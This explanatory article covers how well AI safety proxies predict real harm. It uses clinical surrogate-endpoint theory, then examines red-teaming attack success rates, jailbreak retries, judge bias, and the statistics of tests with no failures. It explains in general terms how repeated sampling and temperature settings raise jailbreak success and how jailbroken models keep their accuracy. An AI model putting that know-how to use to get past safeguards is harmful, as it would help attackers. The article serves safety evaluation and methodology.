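### Causal graphs in which a surrogate fails

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) uses causal graphs to show the main ways a surrogate can fail. The medical examples below come from Fleming's talk in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). The AI examples are hypothetical. An arrow means "affects".

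| Failure | Causal graph | Medical example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy is a by-product | disease → proxy; disease → outcome; treatment → proxy | Mothers with HIV and higher counts of a certain immune cell infect fewer babies, but raising the count with a drug does not reduce transmission | A poorly trained model is rude and gives bad medical advice, and a filter removes only the rudeness |
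| The outcome has a second path | treatment → proxy → outcome; disease → other path → outcome | Clearing resistant bacteria from the gut can leave them on the skin | A chatbot refuses more requests, but the same company's coding tool still answers them |
| The treatment works by a path that the proxy misses | treatment → other path → outcome | Gamma-interferon cut serious infections in children with an immune disorder by 70% without changing the laboratory measure of bacterial killing | Banning abusive accounts reduces attempts at misuse but leaves the attack success rate as it was |
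| The treatment has side effects | treatment → proxy → outcome; treatment → side effect → outcome | The arrhythmia drugs suppressed extra beats and increased deaths | Stricter refusals drive people in crisis away from a chatbot that would have suggested a helpline |

Doctors can use a marker to diagnose a disease or forecast its course even if the marker is only a by-product of the disease. But they may be misled if they treat a change in the marker as evidence that the patient is better off.

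Side effects can make a proxy misleading even when it correlates strongly with the outcome in a randomized trial. Fleming describes a trial of epoetin, a drug that increases red blood cells, in patients with kidney failure. At both the standard and high doses, every 10-point rise in haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, so the investigators could have expected at least 25% fewer deaths. Deaths instead rose by 30%, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots.

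### The surrogate paradox

Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia named this kind of reversal the "surrogate paradox" in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that surrogates meeting several formal definitions then in use could still lead to the paradox.

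Suppose that half of 1,000 untreated patients have frequent extra heartbeats, and that 10% of those patients die, compared with 4% of the others. That makes 50 + 20 = 70 deaths. A drug reduces the number of patients with extra beats, which is the proxy, from 500 to 100. If the death rates stayed the same, there would be 10 + 36 = 46 deaths. But suppose the drug also adds six percentage points to everyone's risk. Then 16% of the 100 patients with extra beats die, as do 10% of the other 900, for a total of 106 deaths. The proxy has improved by 80%, and patients with extra beats still die more often than those without them, with or without the drug, but deaths have risen by about half.

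*Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) lists three possible causes of the paradox. The treatment may do direct harm, as in this example. Something else may influence both the proxy and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the proxy in people whose outcome doesn't depend on the proxy, and worsen it in people whose outcome does.

The last of these can happen without a side effect. Suppose an AI test has 900 requests for insults and 100 for help with poisoning someone. An update cuts the model's compliance from 20% to 5% on insults but raises it from 2% to 6% on poisoning. Overall compliance falls from 18.2% to 5.1%, but if only the answers about poisoning lead to injuries and nothing else changes, injuries triple.

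A randomized trial can show a treatment's average effect on the outcome, but it can't directly show which individuals the treatment harmed, because nobody both receives it and goes without it. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates a surrogate's value under the least favourable assumption that still fits the data. If the data are consistent with the surrogate and the outcome moving in opposite directions, that value shrinks towards zero.

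### Comparing effects across many interventions

Statisticians therefore moved from asking how S and Y relate among the patients in one trial to asking how treatment effects on S and Y relate across many trials. Each trial supplies one pair of numbers, the effect on the surrogate (τ_S) and the effect on the outcome (τ_Y). The usual measure of trial-level surrogacy is

R² = Cov(τ_S, τ_Y)² / (Var(τ_S) × Var(τ_Y))

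Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two effects vary together, and Var is the variance. R² is the share of the variance in outcome effects that a straight line fitted to the pairs accounts for.

Suppose four safety updates lower a model's attack success rate by 10, 20, 30 and 40 points. If they prevent 1, 2, 3 and 4 injuries a month, R² is 1. If they prevent 2, 3, 2 and 3 injuries, R² is only 0.2, although every update improved both measures. If they instead caused 1, 2, 3 and 4 injuries, R² would again be 1, because squaring the correlation removes its sign. A high R² shows that the proxy is informative, but we still have to check whether the slope is positive or negative.

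Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, distinguish this trial-level R² from the same kind of measure calculated for individual patients. They also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify concluding that the treatment affects the outcome. This threshold is often more useful than R² for making decisions.

Fleming gives recurrence of colon cancer as an example of a surrogate that worked. Across 18 trials of chemotherapy after surgery, treatments that reduced or delayed recurrence had a proportionate effect on survival. But Fleming remarked that surrogates tend to work best where researchers need them least, and recurrence comes so shortly before death in this disease that using it saves little time.

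A proxy that has predicted outcomes well for one kind of treatment may also fail to predict them for another. Statins lowered "bad" cholesterol by about 30%, and researchers began to find that reductions of this size predicted better survival. Torcetrapib, given with a statin, lowered bad cholesterol and raised "good" cholesterol, but its trial ended early because more patients taking it died or had heart attacks or strokes.

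### Trial-level surrogacy for AI products

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies this theory to AI products in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026). The paper examines when a team can release a change based on good results in an offline test, without first running an A/B test. An offline test uses a fixed set of tasks, while an A/B test randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one. Each change to the product, such as a new prompt or a different model, corresponds to a clinical trial.

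The paper separates four levels of validity. In its example of a customer support agent, output-level validity means that an AI judge's verdicts on individual replies agree with human verdicts. Cross-system validity means that the models that score best are also the ones people prefer. Unit-level validity, which is Prentice's idea, means that a measure taken on each user captures the whole effect of a change on that user. Trial-level validity means that changes that raise the test score more also solve more customers' problems. Developers normally check the first two, but a decision to release a change depends on trial-level validity.

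Schultzberg proves that neither unit-level nor trial-level surrogacy implies the other. To show that unit-level surrogacy doesn't imply trial-level surrogacy, the proof uses hypothetical changes that raise the score by either 1 or 2 points. In each change, the score captures the whole effect on users, so Prentice's criteria hold. But the total effect on users is equally likely to be +1 or −1, whether the score rises by 1 point or 2, so the size of the rise doesn't help identify which changes benefit users.

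A proxy can have perfect trial-level surrogacy and still violate Prentice's fourth criterion. For example, two thermometers in the same room each have their own random error. Turning up the heating raises both readings by the same average amount, so trial-level surrogacy is perfect because the effect on one can be predicted from the effect on the other. But someone who knows the first reading can still predict the second better by finding out whether the heating is on, which violates the criterion. This is encouraging for AI developers, who usually score a model's outputs and their users' behaviour separately and so have no shared unit on which to check Prentice's criteria.

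### Noise and biased judges

Both effects come from finite samples, and the noise makes a proxy look weaker than it is. Under Schultzberg's assumptions, the R² that a team observes in a large record approaches

observed R² = κ_S × κ_Y × true R²

where each κ is the variance of the true effects divided by that variance plus the noise variance. In the support-agent example, the true effects on the test score have a variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, so κ_S is 4 / 5 = 0.8. For the outcome, both variances are 0.09, so κ_Y is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

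Independent errors inflate the variances in the denominator of R² but don't change the covariance. Teams can correct for this by estimating the noise variances from their samples and subtracting them from the observed variances. In the example, the squared covariance is 0.216 and the observed variances are 5 and 0.18, so R² is 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24. Subtracting the noise leaves variances of 4 and 0.09, which returns R² to 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

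The correction depends on the errors in the score and the outcome being independent. If a team calculates both from the same user sessions, their errors are likely to be correlated, and the correction can then make the proxy look better than it is. In a simulation where the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected estimate averaged 0.98 when the true value was 0.6.

An AI judge can reverse the sign of a measured effect if its accuracy differs between the old and new versions of a system. If it is equally accurate on both, it shrinks the effect but doesn't change its sign. Suppose a change raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The judge wrongly passes 5% of bad replies from either version. It passes 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, because of their style. It then passes 58.55% of all old replies (0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37%) and 58.3% of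 all new ones (0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35%), so a real gain of 2 percentage points appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

This is the systematic error B from the measurement equation in the first section, so testing more replies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error. Schultzberg recommends having people label samples from both versions to check the judge's accuracy on each. If an update changes how the model words harmful answers and the judge then misses more of them, a safety test would make the update look safer than it is.

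### Keeping the evidence after release

Schultzberg uses the corrected relationship to decide whether to release a change, drop it, or run an A/B test. With a true R² of 0.6 and a 10% limit on the chance that a released change has no benefit or harms users, a change is released if the support agent's score rises by at least 2.94 points. It is dropped if the score falls by at least 3.02 points. Even with this fairly strong proxy, the thresholds would decide only 20% of cases, and the other 80% would still need an A/B test.

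When a team uses the rule to release high-scoring changes without an A/B test, it also stops learning how those changes affect users, so it has less evidence about whether the rule still works. Schultzberg simulated a product in which, from the seventh round of changes, larger gains in the score hurt users instead of helping them. The team kept releasing about 19 of every 150 candidates, but 31% of these releases were mistakes, above the rule's intended limit of 10%. Monitoring the experiments that the team still ran detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

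The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the changes that the rule would release anyway. Testing 40% of them caught the problem in 96% of simulations, typically three or four rounds after it began. The tests can run alongside the release, so they need not delay it.

A team also has to decide in advance which changes to group together. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change, each with an R² of zero between the score and the outcome. One class has low average effects on both and the other has high average effects on both, so pooling them gives an R² of 0.81. Anyone who validates a benchmark by comparing very different AI models could be seriously misled when using it to judge small updates to one of them.

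Schultzberg ran a test on real data from 183 headline experiments at the news site Upworthy. The AI model GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. The corrected R² was 0.023. Under the rule, a headline change could be released without an A/B test only if it raised the rating by at least 134 points. The scale had only 100 points, so every change needed a test.

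Clarity was a poor guide to clicks, which is unsurprising because a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. Noise was not the main problem, since κ was 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. The result shows that the method can detect a bad proxy, but it is weak evidence about AI tests designed to measure the outcome more directly.

Clicks, engagement, revenue and resolved support tickets are product metrics, not harms. Schultzberg's paper provides a method for validating safety metrics, but it does not show that any safety test predicts injuries, deaths or completed attacks.

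### What a record for safety measures would need

A comparable record for safety would list many interventions, such as updates to a model's training or filters, and show how much each one changed a test score and harm. OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations, described in the previous section, come close to providing two entries, one for severe mental health symptoms and one for suicide and self-harm. In both cases, failures fell in test conversations and in production. But both entries come from the same update, and a failure in production is an intermediate effect rather than a harm.

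Measuring harm takes far more data. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 each month, and an update halves that rate. An A/B test would need about 4.7 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a month, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a test for some harms, if it could find out about them, but no company could do so for mass-casualty attacks.

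The individual entries could be less precise than that, because the noise correction works on the whole record, but imprecise entries make the corrected estimate less accurate. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 interventions and a true R² of 0.5, the corrected estimate was typically off by 0.28 when the noise variance was twice that of the true effects. A single developer is unlikely to make 200 comparable safety updates before its models and users change, so companies would probably have to combine their records, while still keeping updates that retrain a model separate from those that add a filter.

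Developers could start with outcomes that are easier to observe. OpenAI, for example, has forecast rates of misbehaviour before release and compared the forecasts with the rates afterwards. But validating each link separately does not validate the whole path. If R² is 0.5 between a test and misbehaviour in production, and also 0.5 between that misbehaviour and harm, the R² between the test and harm could be anything from 0 to 1, so at least some of the record would have to include harm itself.

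Withholding a promising suicide safeguard from a random half of users would be hard to defend, but a company that releases updates gradually could choose at random who gets them first and compare the groups before everyone has them. Randomization works less well for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who meets the stricter version can open another account or switch to a competitor's model. Harm may then move from one group to the other, or out of the experiment. Attackers also develop new methods, and last year's relationship between test scores and harm may not hold for them.

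Researchers might not need to observe the outcome for everyone. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) study AI models that predict heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can compare the predictions before and after a treatment to estimate its effect. An accurate model can still misjudge a treatment that works in a way the recordings don't show, and doctors can't check for this without real outcomes. The researchers propose observing the outcomes of a small number of patients and using them to correct the predictions for the rest. An AI company could similarly follow up a random sample of consenting users, including some whose conversations looked safe, and use what happened to them to correct the estimates it makes from transcripts.

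## Red-teaming success rates

A record that relates safety updates to harm would need a test score for each update. For deliberate misuse, that score is usually an attack success rate from red teaming, in which testers pose as attackers. The rate depends on the testers' choices as well as on the system, and some of those choices can raise it from 20% to nearly 100%.

### How testers produce the rate

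Testers first need a set of harmful requests, such as a request for help with a phishing website. They can send each request unchanged or alter it to make the model more likely to comply, which is called jailbreaking. They also choose the system's settings, such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers to the same request vary.

A judge then decides whether each answer counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for phrases typical of a refusal, or another AI model. Finally, the testers need a rule for combining the results of several tries at the same request.

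Published figures often leave unclear how repeated tries at the same request are counted. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is also misleading, because attack success rates usually count goals achieved, not attacks that worked. Suppose testers try each of 100 requests 50 times, and 200 of the 5,000 tries succeed, spread over 60 requests. Then 4% of tries succeeded, but 60% of requests succeeded at least once. A paper could report either figure as the attack success rate.

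### The probability behind the rate

Chouldechova's group treats the rate as an estimate of an attack success probability, α, which depends on a threat model with three parts. The success criterion, s, states exactly which answers are unacceptable. The goal distribution, D, describes what attackers ask for and how often. The conditions cover everything else about the attack, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge of the system. For a single try,

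α = Pr[s(L(x), x) = 1], with x drawn from D

where x is a request and L(x) is the system's answer to it under those conditions. A real test replaces s with a judge and D with a list of requests.

Two rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate estimates its own probability accurately (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, for example, lacks conceptual coherence, and recruiting more patients would not fix this.

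A red-teaming success rate may not be a valid measure of risk if some of the requests tested are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier evaluation by Chu and colleagues, in which models complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first try, with no jailbreak. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one asking how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses.

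Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem. If a model fails more often on requests about crime than on requests about hate speech, the crime requests may just have been more effective attacks. The comparison would be meaningful if both sets were sampled from real users' requests, because the rates would describe how the system behaves in use.

### One try compared with 392

The rule for combining repeated attempts can affect the success rate more than the attack itself does. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method succeeded on 89% of requests against a version of the Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the older method had one answer per request, while the new one had 392 (eight under each of 49 system settings), from which a program picked the most promising for the judge.

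To separate the effect of the settings from that of repetition, Chouldechova's team sampled 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting, and added two higher temperatures. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the one-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries, however, climbed as temperature rose. (The one-try rate of the 7-billion-parameter version rose more, so for that model the settings did have some effect of their own.)

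The average stayed flat because the higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed while giving a small chance to others that had practically never succeeded. The same average can lead to very different success rates over repeated tries. In an extreme case, if 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do, the rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. If every request instead has a 20% chance on each try, the rate is also 20% after one try but practically 100% after 49.

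Repeating a plain request many times can produce a success rate close to that of a sophisticated attack. Chu's group tested 17 jailbreak methods, counting a request as a success if any of about 50 tries worked, and the best method reached 88% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Chouldechova's team sent the same model the 160 requests unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The two groups used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Chu's group had reported a baseline of 31% for unaltered requests to this model, from one try per request, and most of their jailbreaks scored below 60%.

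### The arithmetic of retries

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then K failures in a row have probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

Tries are independent if the result of one doesn't change the chance of success on the next. The table gives the chance of at least one success for four values of p.

| Chance per try | 20 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
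|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 32% |

A developer who halves an attack's chance of success per try from 10% to 5% can truthfully report a 50% improvement. But the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls only from 88% to 64% over 20 tries, and hardly falls over 100. To keep that chance below 1% over 392 tries, the developer would need to reduce the chance per try to about 1 in 39,000.

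Still, halving p doubles the average number of tries before the first success, from 10 to 20. That could reduce harm if attackers give up easily, or if the company suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests. The simple formula doesn't account for suspensions, which limit K, or for attackers learning from their failures, which raises p. The expected-harm product from earlier also needs a consistent unit. If it counts people with a harmful goal, p has to be the chance that a person succeeds in at least one of their tries, and a one-try rate will be too low.

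### Requests that are not alike

The formula uses a single p, but some requests are much harder to get answered than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts at 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, on several leading models. The success rate for each request approached 100% exponentially fast as attempts increased, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests rose much more slowly for most of the models, because a small fraction of requests had an extremely low chance of success on each attempt.

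Putting the average success rate per try, p, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n overstates the share of requests that succeed within n tries whenever requests differ in success rate and n is more than 1. Suppose half the requests succeed on 19.9% of tries and half on 0.1%. The average is 10%, so the formula gives 88% after 20 tries. But by then 99% of the easy requests and 2% of the hard ones will have succeeded, or about 50% overall. After 392 tries, the overall figure is 66%, while the formula gives practically 100%.

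Estimating p for each request, applying the formula to each and averaging the results tends to err in the other direction, by underestimating the success rate over many tries. A request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding on each try has a 90% chance of never succeeding in a test of 100 tries. If it never does, the tester would record its p as zero and predict that it will never succeed, when its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries is 63%.

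Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. For 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, they used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The request-by-request calculation underestimated the rate by 12.04 percentage points on average and never overestimated it. In one case it predicted 77% when the true rate was 93%.

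Their own method assumes that the chances of success vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of tries, this gives

rate after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − rate after n tries) × (n / N)^b

where b comes from the fitted curve. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and b is 0.3, then each tenfold increase in tries halves the share still holding out. The rate would be about 80% after 1,000 tries and 90% after 10,000. The average error of this method was 1.66 points, and in the case above it predicted 89%.

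The same data show that attacks may rank differently after more tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was ahead on the first try, but another had overtaken it by the 15th. Feng and colleagues also predicted how many tries an attack needs to succeed on 95% of requests, which is closer to a measure of the attacker's effort than a success rate is. In three cases, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

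Statisticians have not settled on which curve describes how success increases with the number of tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that it is a clean power law, and instead models the differences between requests with a log-normal distribution. The choice matters most for requests with a very low chance of success, which hardly ever succeed in a short test. Feng's method has done well when extrapolating tenfold, but that is weak evidence for extrapolating a thousandfold. The fitted values also apply to only one set of requests and one testing method, and would have to be estimated again for another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that 100 tries count as 100 only if they really differ, and recommends reporting the number of distinct responses as a share of the tries.

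### Errors by the judge

The previous section's calculation for a biased judge carries over to red teaming. If a judge flags a share t of the harmful answers and a share f of the harmless ones, the expected one-try rate is

expected rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. For the second system, it flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones, which gives 60%. Most of the judge's errors are missed harm for the first system and false alarms for the second.

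Testers could also use the hand-labelled samples that Schultzberg recommends to estimate t and f for each system and correct the rates. Rearranging the equation gives α = (rate − f) / (t − f), which is 50% for both systems in the example.

False alarms inflate the measured success rate most when harmful answers are rare. If 1% of answers are harmful (α), and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers (t) and 5% of harmless ones (f), the measured rate is 5.9%, and about 85% of the recorded successes are false. Retries increase the inflation. By the arithmetic above, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers at random would record a success on 98% of requests after 392 tries, even if the system never gave a harmful answer. The inflation would usually be smaller in practice, because real errors are probably less random. A judge may make the same mistake about similar answers.

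Changing the judge can change which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues for one attack on two Anthropic models. The attack's success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested how common such instability is. They attacked three models with Garak, a widely used open-source program that runs attacks automatically and reports their success rates. They scored each answer twice, once with Garak's default judge for that type of attack, usually a fixed rule, and once with the AI model Grok-4.1. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, on more than half in six categories, and on 97% in one.

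The success rate can change by at most the share of answers on which the judges disagree, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel. To estimate which judge was right, Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. In the 22 unstable categories, Grok-4.1's judgments matched the reference on 89% of answers and the default judges' on 72%. For requests to write malware, the default matched on only 21%. But the defaults did better in four categories, so replacing every rule with an AI judge would have made some results worse. Even with the AI judge, uncertainty from judging reached plus or minus 33 percentage points.

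These accuracy figures depend on how accurate the reference model is. It matched human labels on 93% of a sample of 200 answers, but the paper's first author alone supplied those labels. The finding that the judges disagree is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the reference model.

AI judges can also be unreliable when the attack or the model under test differs from what they were validated on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, and found that in these cases the judges often performed close to chance. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful did not solve the problem. A judge's high accuracy in its original validation may therefore not carry over to a new attack, which is often what testers want to measure.

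### Whether the answer is any use

Even a perfect measure of whether a model complied would not show whether its answer was correct enough to help an attacker. Checking real weapons instructions would be dangerous and require rare expertise, so researchers instead measure how much an attack lowers the quality of the model's answers to harmless questions.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models treat ordinary mathematics and biology questions as forbidden, by instruction, further training or rewording. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

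tax = (accuracy without restrictions − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without restrictions

The second accuracy counts only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so that refusals don't count as wrong answers. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and how often a jailbreak succeeded had no clear relation to how good the answers were. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%, so a success rate alone would have overstated what these attacks could achieve.

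Nikolić's group compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found no sign that larger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by Anthropic researchers, found that among more recent models, the more capable ones did lose less. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. The most effective jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

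The two studies used different models and jailbreaks, so both may be right about what they tested. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Their evidence is more relevant to current systems because it covers newer models and mostly uses jailbreaks from experienced testers. But all the models come from one company, the questions were multiple-choice, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and averaged 40% in a preliminary test of a longer task.

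If the trend holds, jailbreaks can produce more useful answers even when the attack success rate stays the same. Suppose jailbreaks get an answer to 10% of requests from both an older and a newer model. Without a jailbreak, the older model is right 60% of the time, and it loses 33.1% of that accuracy when jailbroken. The newer model is right 90% of the time and loses 7.7%. The older model then gives about 4 correct answers per 100 requests and the newer one about 8.

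### What a fixed protocol can show

Red teaming is valuable even without a reliable rate. One harmful answer, once a competent person has confirmed it, proves that the system can produce it, and it gives the developer something to fix. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an existence proof and direct their criticism only at rates that people use for comparison. (Finding no harmful answer proves much less.)

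Success rates can also be useful for comparing two versions of one system if the testers keep the requests, attacks, settings, number of tries and judge the same. The requests need not represent what real attackers want if the testers only want to know whether the new version does better on this particular test. A judge with the same error rates on both versions only shrinks the difference between their one-try success rates. For example, if the judge's true positive rate is 60 percentage points higher than its false positive rate, a true fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 6.

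But Chouldechova's group warns that standardizing the test is not enough. The judge's error rates may change with an update, as they did in the support-agent example. The new version's training data may also include the test requests, in which case the model could do well on them without resisting other requests any better.

Even a well-run comparison is imprecise when the test set is small. If attacks succeed on 16 of HarmBench's 159 requests, or 10%, the 95% confidence interval for similar requests runs from about 6% to 16%. A fall to 7% in the next version of the model could easily be due to chance. More tries per request would not help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having so few requests. Comparing the versions request by request does help, because both then face the same mix of easy and hard requests.

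### What to report with the rate

Chouldechova's group recommends stating the threat model first: what counts as success, which goals the requests represent, and what the attacker can do. Testers should check that complying with each request would meet the success criterion. They should report the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack, and correct for those errors where the rates differ a lot.

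Because the success rate rises with repeated tries, readers need to know how many requests testers used, how many times they tried each one, and how they combined the results. Readers also need the rate at several numbers of tries to see how quickly it rises. Publishing the number of successes for each request would let other researchers calculate the rate for a different number of tries. Testers should also report the system's exact version and settings, including whether its filters were on. Where they can safely measure the accuracy of the answers, they should report it separately.

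A usable report on a hypothetical chatbot might read as follows. Testers drew 200 requests from last month's fraud attempts and sent each one 100 times to the current version with its usual settings and filters. The system gave a prohibited answer on 3% of tries, and at least once for 24 of the 200 requests (12%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 17%). Human reviewers confirmed at least one prohibited answer for each of the 24 requests, and also read a random sample of the answers that the judge had marked harmless. On harmless questions of similar difficulty, the same attacks reduced the model's accuracy by a tenth. The report would also give these figures for the previous version, tested on the same requests.

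## What a test with no failures shows about rare harms

Suppose testers send a system the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, and it refuses every one. Its attack success rate is zero, but its true failure rate may be higher. A system that fails on one request in 1,000 would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time. The rarer a harm is, the more often a test for it finds no failures, so developers need to know which failure rates such a result rules out.

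### The rule of three

By the same arithmetic as for retries, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability of failure on each. To find an upper bound on p, we look for the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication.

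The table applies the bound to a hypothetical system with 300 million uses.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 300 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% (1 in 101) | 3 million |
| 520 | 0.57% (1 in 174) | 1.7 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% (1 in 33,000) | 9,000 |

Testers would need about 900 million clean trials to bring the last column down to one failure. That column assumes that the test prompts are typical of all uses. If they represent only requests for harmful help, and one use in 10,000 is such a request, the upper bound applies to only 30,000 uses. It would then be about 172 failures after 520 clean trials, and about one after 100,000.

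Treating the bound as an estimate can mislead, because it is a pessimistic limit. Suppose one model has no failures in 300 trials and another has none in 100. Their bounds are about 1% and 3%, but the second model looks worse only because testers ran fewer trials on it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about such comparisons and adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several bounds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the clean result with other evidence, such as how often similar systems fail, instead of relying on an upper bound to be cautious.

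### A clean result as evidence

The bound doesn't show how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is risky divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. If a risky system fails at rate p_u and an acceptable one at rate p_s, the ratio for a clean result is

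Λ₀ = ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^n

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. With 520 prompts, a risky rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would put the chance of the higher one at 44% after it, down from 50%. Even if the alternative were a system that never fails, the ratio would be 0.59, so the test is too small to give strong evidence about failures this rare.

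When both rates are low, the number of clean trials needed to shift the odds by a factor of k is

n ≈ ln k / (p_u − p_s)

A test of 138 prompts with no failures doubles the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. Multiplying those odds by ten takes 458 prompts. Doubling the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% takes 1,386. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as a practical limit for a benchmark. At that size, a test with no failures can double the odds in favor of half a given failure rate over the full rate only if the full rate is above about 1 in 72,000.

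How strong the evidence of safety needs to be depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose regulators think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and consider releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. They would need test results that raise the odds of the model being safe to 100 to 1. If a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one, that takes 915 prompts without a failure when the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, and 92,097 when it fails on 0.01%.

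Comparing two models takes more data than testing one because both failure rates are unknown. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model. AdvBench can therefore provide good evidence that one model's failure rate is below 1%, but it is too small to show reliably that a new version has halved that rate.

### One failure compared with none

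If one of the n trials fails, the likelihood ratio becomes

Λ₁ = (p_u / p_s) × ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^(n − 1)

In a test of 520 prompts, a single failure shifts the odds towards the risky rate (0.1%) and away from the acceptable rate (0.05%) by a factor of 1.54. A test with no failures shifts them the other way by a factor of only 1.30 (1 / 0.77). When failures are very rare, a test with no failures is likely at either rate, but a failure is about twice as likely if the rate is twice as high.

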